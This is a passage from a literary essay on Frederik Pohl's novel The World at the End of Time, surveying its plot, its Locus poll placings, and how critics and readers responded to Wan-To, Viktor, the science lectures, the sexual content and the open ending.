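### Ruin and rescue

*Book Review* describes Wan-To as preserving the colony, and in a way he does. He froze Newmanhome, stranded the *Argosy* and cut the colonists off from everyone else. But the stars he moved also carried them away from a war in which he was prepared, if necessary, to blow up every star in the galaxy except his own, while Earth was left behind and died.

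Four thousand years pass for the people on Newmanhome, as they would have if the planet had stayed put. The speed gives them no extra years, but it leaves them with a burning sun at a time when nobody else has one.

Wan-To has to live through all the time that they skip, and by then he has very little energy left. On the figures above, proton decay in a dead star that began with the Sun's mass would give off about a fortieth of a watt, roughly the power of a television's standby light. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. According to Daney, Wan-To even considers moving into a black hole.

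Wan-To then receives a tachyon signal from the stars he sent away. He used to avoid communicating by tachyon because it reveals the sender's location to anyone listening, but that no longer matters now that his rivals are gone. He prepares to move to those stars and intends to destroy the small creatures there if they become a nuisance.

The threat is serious because Floom-eppit did exactly this. But Floom-eppit once lived in a star with living things around it, and they came to harm only when they annoyed him. He also had hundreds of billions of other stars to choose from. The group that Five moved had only about a dozen stars, so Wan-To has good reason not to blow one up. This scarcity would protect the suns better than the people, since Five needed only a few bursts of plasma to wreck the *Ark*.

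## How critics and readers received the book

The trade magazine Publishers Weekly gave the novel a lukewarm review in June 1990. The reviewer found the prose as fluent as expected from Pohl but saw nothing very ambitious in the characters or societies of either story, and predicted that fans would mind that the humans never confront Wan-To.

Science fiction critics were kinder. Dan Chow and Russell Letson both reviewed the book in the July issue of *Locus*, the field's main news magazine. Miquel Barceló quotes both reviews in his prologue to the Spanish edition and calls them frankly favourable. He adds that *Locus* didn't usually review a book twice. But the *Locus* index shows three other books with two reviews each in the same issue, so the double review is weaker evidence of excitement than he suggests.

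Chow called it Pohl's most ambitious book since the Heechee series, which began with *Gateway*. The latest Heechee novel had come out in 1987, so Chow may have been comparing the new book with only three years' work. Barceló strengthens the compliment by calling it Pohl's most ambitious since *Gateway*, published thirteen years before it.

Letson's opinion of the book improved as he read. Chapter 2, which explains how long a light year is, struck him as a novel for dim teenagers, and he wondered whether the book would ever become more adult. By chapter 6 he no longer felt Pohl nudging him every paragraph or two. He ended by calling it a sort of scrambled *Star Maker*, after Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel, whose narrator travels through the whole history of the cosmos as a disembodied mind. The comparison is about scale, but it also fits because some of Stapledon's stars are intelligent.

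*Locus* also marked the book "Recommended" in its listings, signed with the initials of its editor, Charles N. Brown. The Book-of-the-Month Club reprinted it that October. Don D'Ammassa reviewed it for *Science Fiction Chronicle* in September 1990, Gene DeWeese and Andrew M. Andrews for the same autumn issue of *Science Fiction Review*, and Darrell Schweitzer for *Aboriginal Science Fiction* early in 1991. Mat Coward reviewed it in *Paperback Inferno* and Alan Stewart in *SF Commentary*, both in 1992.

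### Its standing among Pohl's novels

In the 1991 edition of *Locus*'s annual poll on the previous year's best books, readers placed *The World at the End of Time* eighteenth of the 26 science fiction novels listed in the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1991*. Dan Simmons won with *The Fall of Hyperion*, and Arthur C. Clarke's new novel came twenty-third.

The Science Fiction Awards Database also gives the placings of Pohl's other novels. These are the ones from 1984 to 1994 that placed in the science fiction novel category:

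| Novel | Published | Place in the *Locus* poll |
|---|---|---|
| *Heechee Rendezvous* | 1984 | 3rd |
| *The Coming of the Quantum Cats* | 1986 | 9th |
| *The Annals of the Heechee* | 1987 | 6th |
| *Homegoing* | 1989 | 16th |
| *The World at the End of Time* | 1990 | 18th |
| *Mining the Oort* | 1992 | 18th |
| *The Voices of Heaven* | 1994 | 18th |

Pohl's novels had begun to place lower before this book. None published after 1987 placed higher than sixteenth, so the 1991 result probably reflects how voters felt about his new novels in general more than any particular dislike of Wan-To. Voters put his novella *Stopping at Slowyear* second in 1993, so they hadn't lost interest in him altogether.

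David Pringle included the novel in the 1994 edition of *The Ultimate Guide to Science Fiction*, a modest honour because the guide summarizes hundreds of books. The database lists no other guide or recommended list that includes the novel, compared with about twenty in total for *Gateway*.

Ordinary readers like the book more than its place in the histories would suggest. By July 2026 it had 2,382 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.99 out of five. Seventy-three per cent were four or five stars, and fewer than 5 per cent were one or two. Its average on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, is lower, at 3.67. Neither figure comes from a random sample, since people who choose an old Pohl novel about the death of the universe probably already like such books. The blogger behind *Book Review*, who chose it after reading too many books on religion and war, gave it an A-minus. Nicoll returned to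 it in November 2025 and describes Wan-To as having "buyer's remorse" about his copies.

### Wan-To or Viktor?

Christian Thorpe, reviewing the book on Goodreads in 2026, would have given the human story three stars at most and a novel about Wan-To alone an easy five. Joseph Sobanski found Viktor as selfish in adulthood as in boyhood, called Wan-To a joy by comparison, and remarked that the aliens seem more human than the humans. Rubén Horcajada at first preferred the colonists, but as the story moved through the ages he grew more impatient to find out what would happen to Wan-To than to humanity.

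Other reviewers defend Viktor. Charles Daney thinks he is the only character developed enough to sympathize with, and finds little to admire in the plasma minds. In *The World at the End of Time Book Review*, Ben Espen calls him "a bit of an anti-hero" who needs until the end of time to stop being selfish. Espen liked him anyway, and wonders whether he winced at some of Viktor's behaviour because he recognized himself in it. The Professor, a pseudonymous Goodreads reviewer, thinks Pohl deliberately chose an ordinary, impulsive man over a hero, and reads the book partly as the story of how Viktor grows up.

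A Czech reviewer on the same site complains more specifically that Viktor is mostly passive and gets drawn into the important events at the last minute. The reviewer compares the novel to a tour of a science fiction museum in which the next room is four thousand years away. That's fair to much of the plot. Bu freezes Viktor for the first of his two long sleeps and the colonists freeze him for the second, and nothing he does in between could affect the war. Wan-To, by contrast, constantly lies, sets traps and builds decoys, and he usually finds out whether they worked. This may be why he is more fun to read about, even for people who find him childish.

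Antoni also thought Wan-To was the most interesting part of the book, at least at first, but wanted him to be stranger. He drew a comparison with Tiptree's *Up the Walls of the World* to show that a writer can make such a vast being believable without giving it so many human habits. By contrast, a LibraryThing reader found Wan-To more believable than the bizarre life forms that other authors work hard to invent.

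### Science lessons

Tim Hicks, on Goodreads, thought the plot "meh" but didn't mind, because it gave Pohl a framework for the science. He says Pohl explains astrophysics as if to an intelligent listener. Shannon Cooke, who reread the book as an adult more than 25 years after first reading it, thinks Pohl blends in the lectures well, although he often seems to care more about them than about the characters. Antoni had less patience for the lectures and says he looks for a different kind of book when he wants to learn technical concepts. One LibraryThing reader had to push through to the end and complained that pleasure reading shouldn't be a return to school.

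In his prologue to Pohl's novel, Barceló warns readers about the naive, instructive tone of the early chapters but says it fades as Viktor matures. Viktor's youth explains the scenes in which adults teach him things, but Pohl also lectures in chapter 1, where there is no child. He describes a sample of a million atoms from Wan-To's star, of which about 935,000 are hydrogen and 63,000 are helium, and compares the star to a very dry martini, with hydrogen as the gin and helium as the vermouth. Pohl seems to have enjoyed explaining things in any scene, and readers who like this passage will probably like the rest.

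The slow start led Chris, a Goodreads reviewer, to give up soon after page 25, where Pohl reveals that Viktor has been awake for only four days. Chris thought far too much had happened for four days, and concluded that an editor had made Pohl pad the book to 400 pages. He offers no evidence for this, and he seems to have overlooked that Viktor lived on the ship before his first freezing. Nikola Bornova nearly gave up in the first third because she disliked all the characters, but she was glad she carried on, since no other book had left her feeling so tiny in space and time.

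Readers also disagree about how original the central idea is. Both Barceló and Antoni compare the novel with Poul Anderson's *Tau Zero* (1970), in which a starship that cannot slow down gets so close to the speed of light that its crew outlive the universe. Barceló thinks Pohl may have written the definitive novel of this kind, while Antoni says the idea loses its novelty for anyone who knows a similar book. Antoni is right that the time dilation wasn't new. But Pohl's colonists, unlike Anderson's crew, don't understand what is happening to them, and Pohl also follows a character who has to live through all the time that the travellers skip.

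### Sex and the gay couple

Readers complain about the sex for different reasons. Lost Planet Airman, on Goodreads, found too much of it relative to the action and thought. Daney was disappointed that the details weren't salacious enough to be interesting, and found it odd that a 1990 novel always uses the phrase "making love". Dalibor considered a lower rating because of what he calls almost infantile babble about who desires whom.

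Sobanski's objection is more serious. Viktor is given no choice about becoming the partner of the scientist who is curious about Old Earth's lovemaking. Sobanski points out that this male fantasy would be a horror story if the sexes were reversed. The Professor accepts that a new colony has good reason to care about reproduction, but thinks Pohl contrived to turn Viktor into a kept man.

Cooke was most troubled by a couple of pages near the end in which, she says, the narrator is homophobic about two men raising a son together. The Professor credits Pohl with a positive portrayal of a gay couple in the same episode, two years before *Star Trek: The Next Generation* made a faltering attempt at something similar. They largely agree that Viktor is uncomfortable in the couple's home and gets over it, although Cooke notes that he never does so explicitly. They differ over whether the prejudice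 is only Viktor's or also the book's.

Cooke calls the couple healthy and their son happy and well adjusted, which suggests that Pohl didn't share Viktor's unease, since a writer who did would have had little reason to make the family so likeable. But her complaint doesn't depend on Pohl's opinions. She asks whether readers need to see anyone judge such a family in a future where humanity has changed so much, and Pohl could easily have left the judging out.

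### The ending

The novel stops with Wan-To preparing to move to the colonists' stars, while the colonists know nothing about him. Michael Gerardi felt as if the film had run out and the theatre lights had come on. He complained that 400 pages of preparation led to no resolution, because no human ever learns what happened or why. Lost Planet Airman wondered whether Pohl had planned a sequel or had run into a deadline. Craig, who thought this may be Pohl's best hard science fiction apart from *Gateway*, also wondered about a sequel but said Pohl might have wanted readers to choose their own ending.

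The deadline theory looks weak if the Nebraska lecturer was right that Pohl mostly started from his endings. No sequel appeared, although Pohl lived for another twenty-three years and was still publishing novels in 2011, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database. He may have planned one and lost interest.

Antoni disliked the book but gives the best defence of keeping the two stories apart. He says the difference in scale makes a real meeting unworkable, and that Pohl is consistent in refusing to force one. This is a better reply to the Publishers Weekly reviewer, who wanted a confrontation, than to Gerardi, who wanted somebody to find out the truth, because Pohl could have arranged that without a battle. Five's machinery is on Nebo, in the colonists' own system, and Gerardi points out that exploring the planet might have taught them something. Viktor spends most of his life wanting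 to know why the stars moved, so it's reasonable to feel cheated when he never finds out.

In *The World at the End of Time Book Review*, Espen says Pohl strongly implies that Wan-To and the humans will collide and that Wan-To will fail that test. He thinks that humans, though fragile, have the advantage of being able to change. He compares the two sides to the men and elves in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the elves lose the world to men because they cannot adapt.

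The colony's history supports half of this. Its people build three very different societies in a little over four thousand local years, and according to Dalibor they have begun sending probes to the other surviving stars. But Wan-To has adapted too. He was living in a star when the war began and later learned to get by on decaying protons, a bigger change than any the colonists have made. The humans also don't know he is coming, and Five, a much weaker mind, destroyed one of their ships within moments of deciding it was dangerous. Espen admits that Wan-To is clearly superior to any human. To win, the humans would need time to discover him and some way to hurt him or bargain with him, and Pohl doesn't show them with either.
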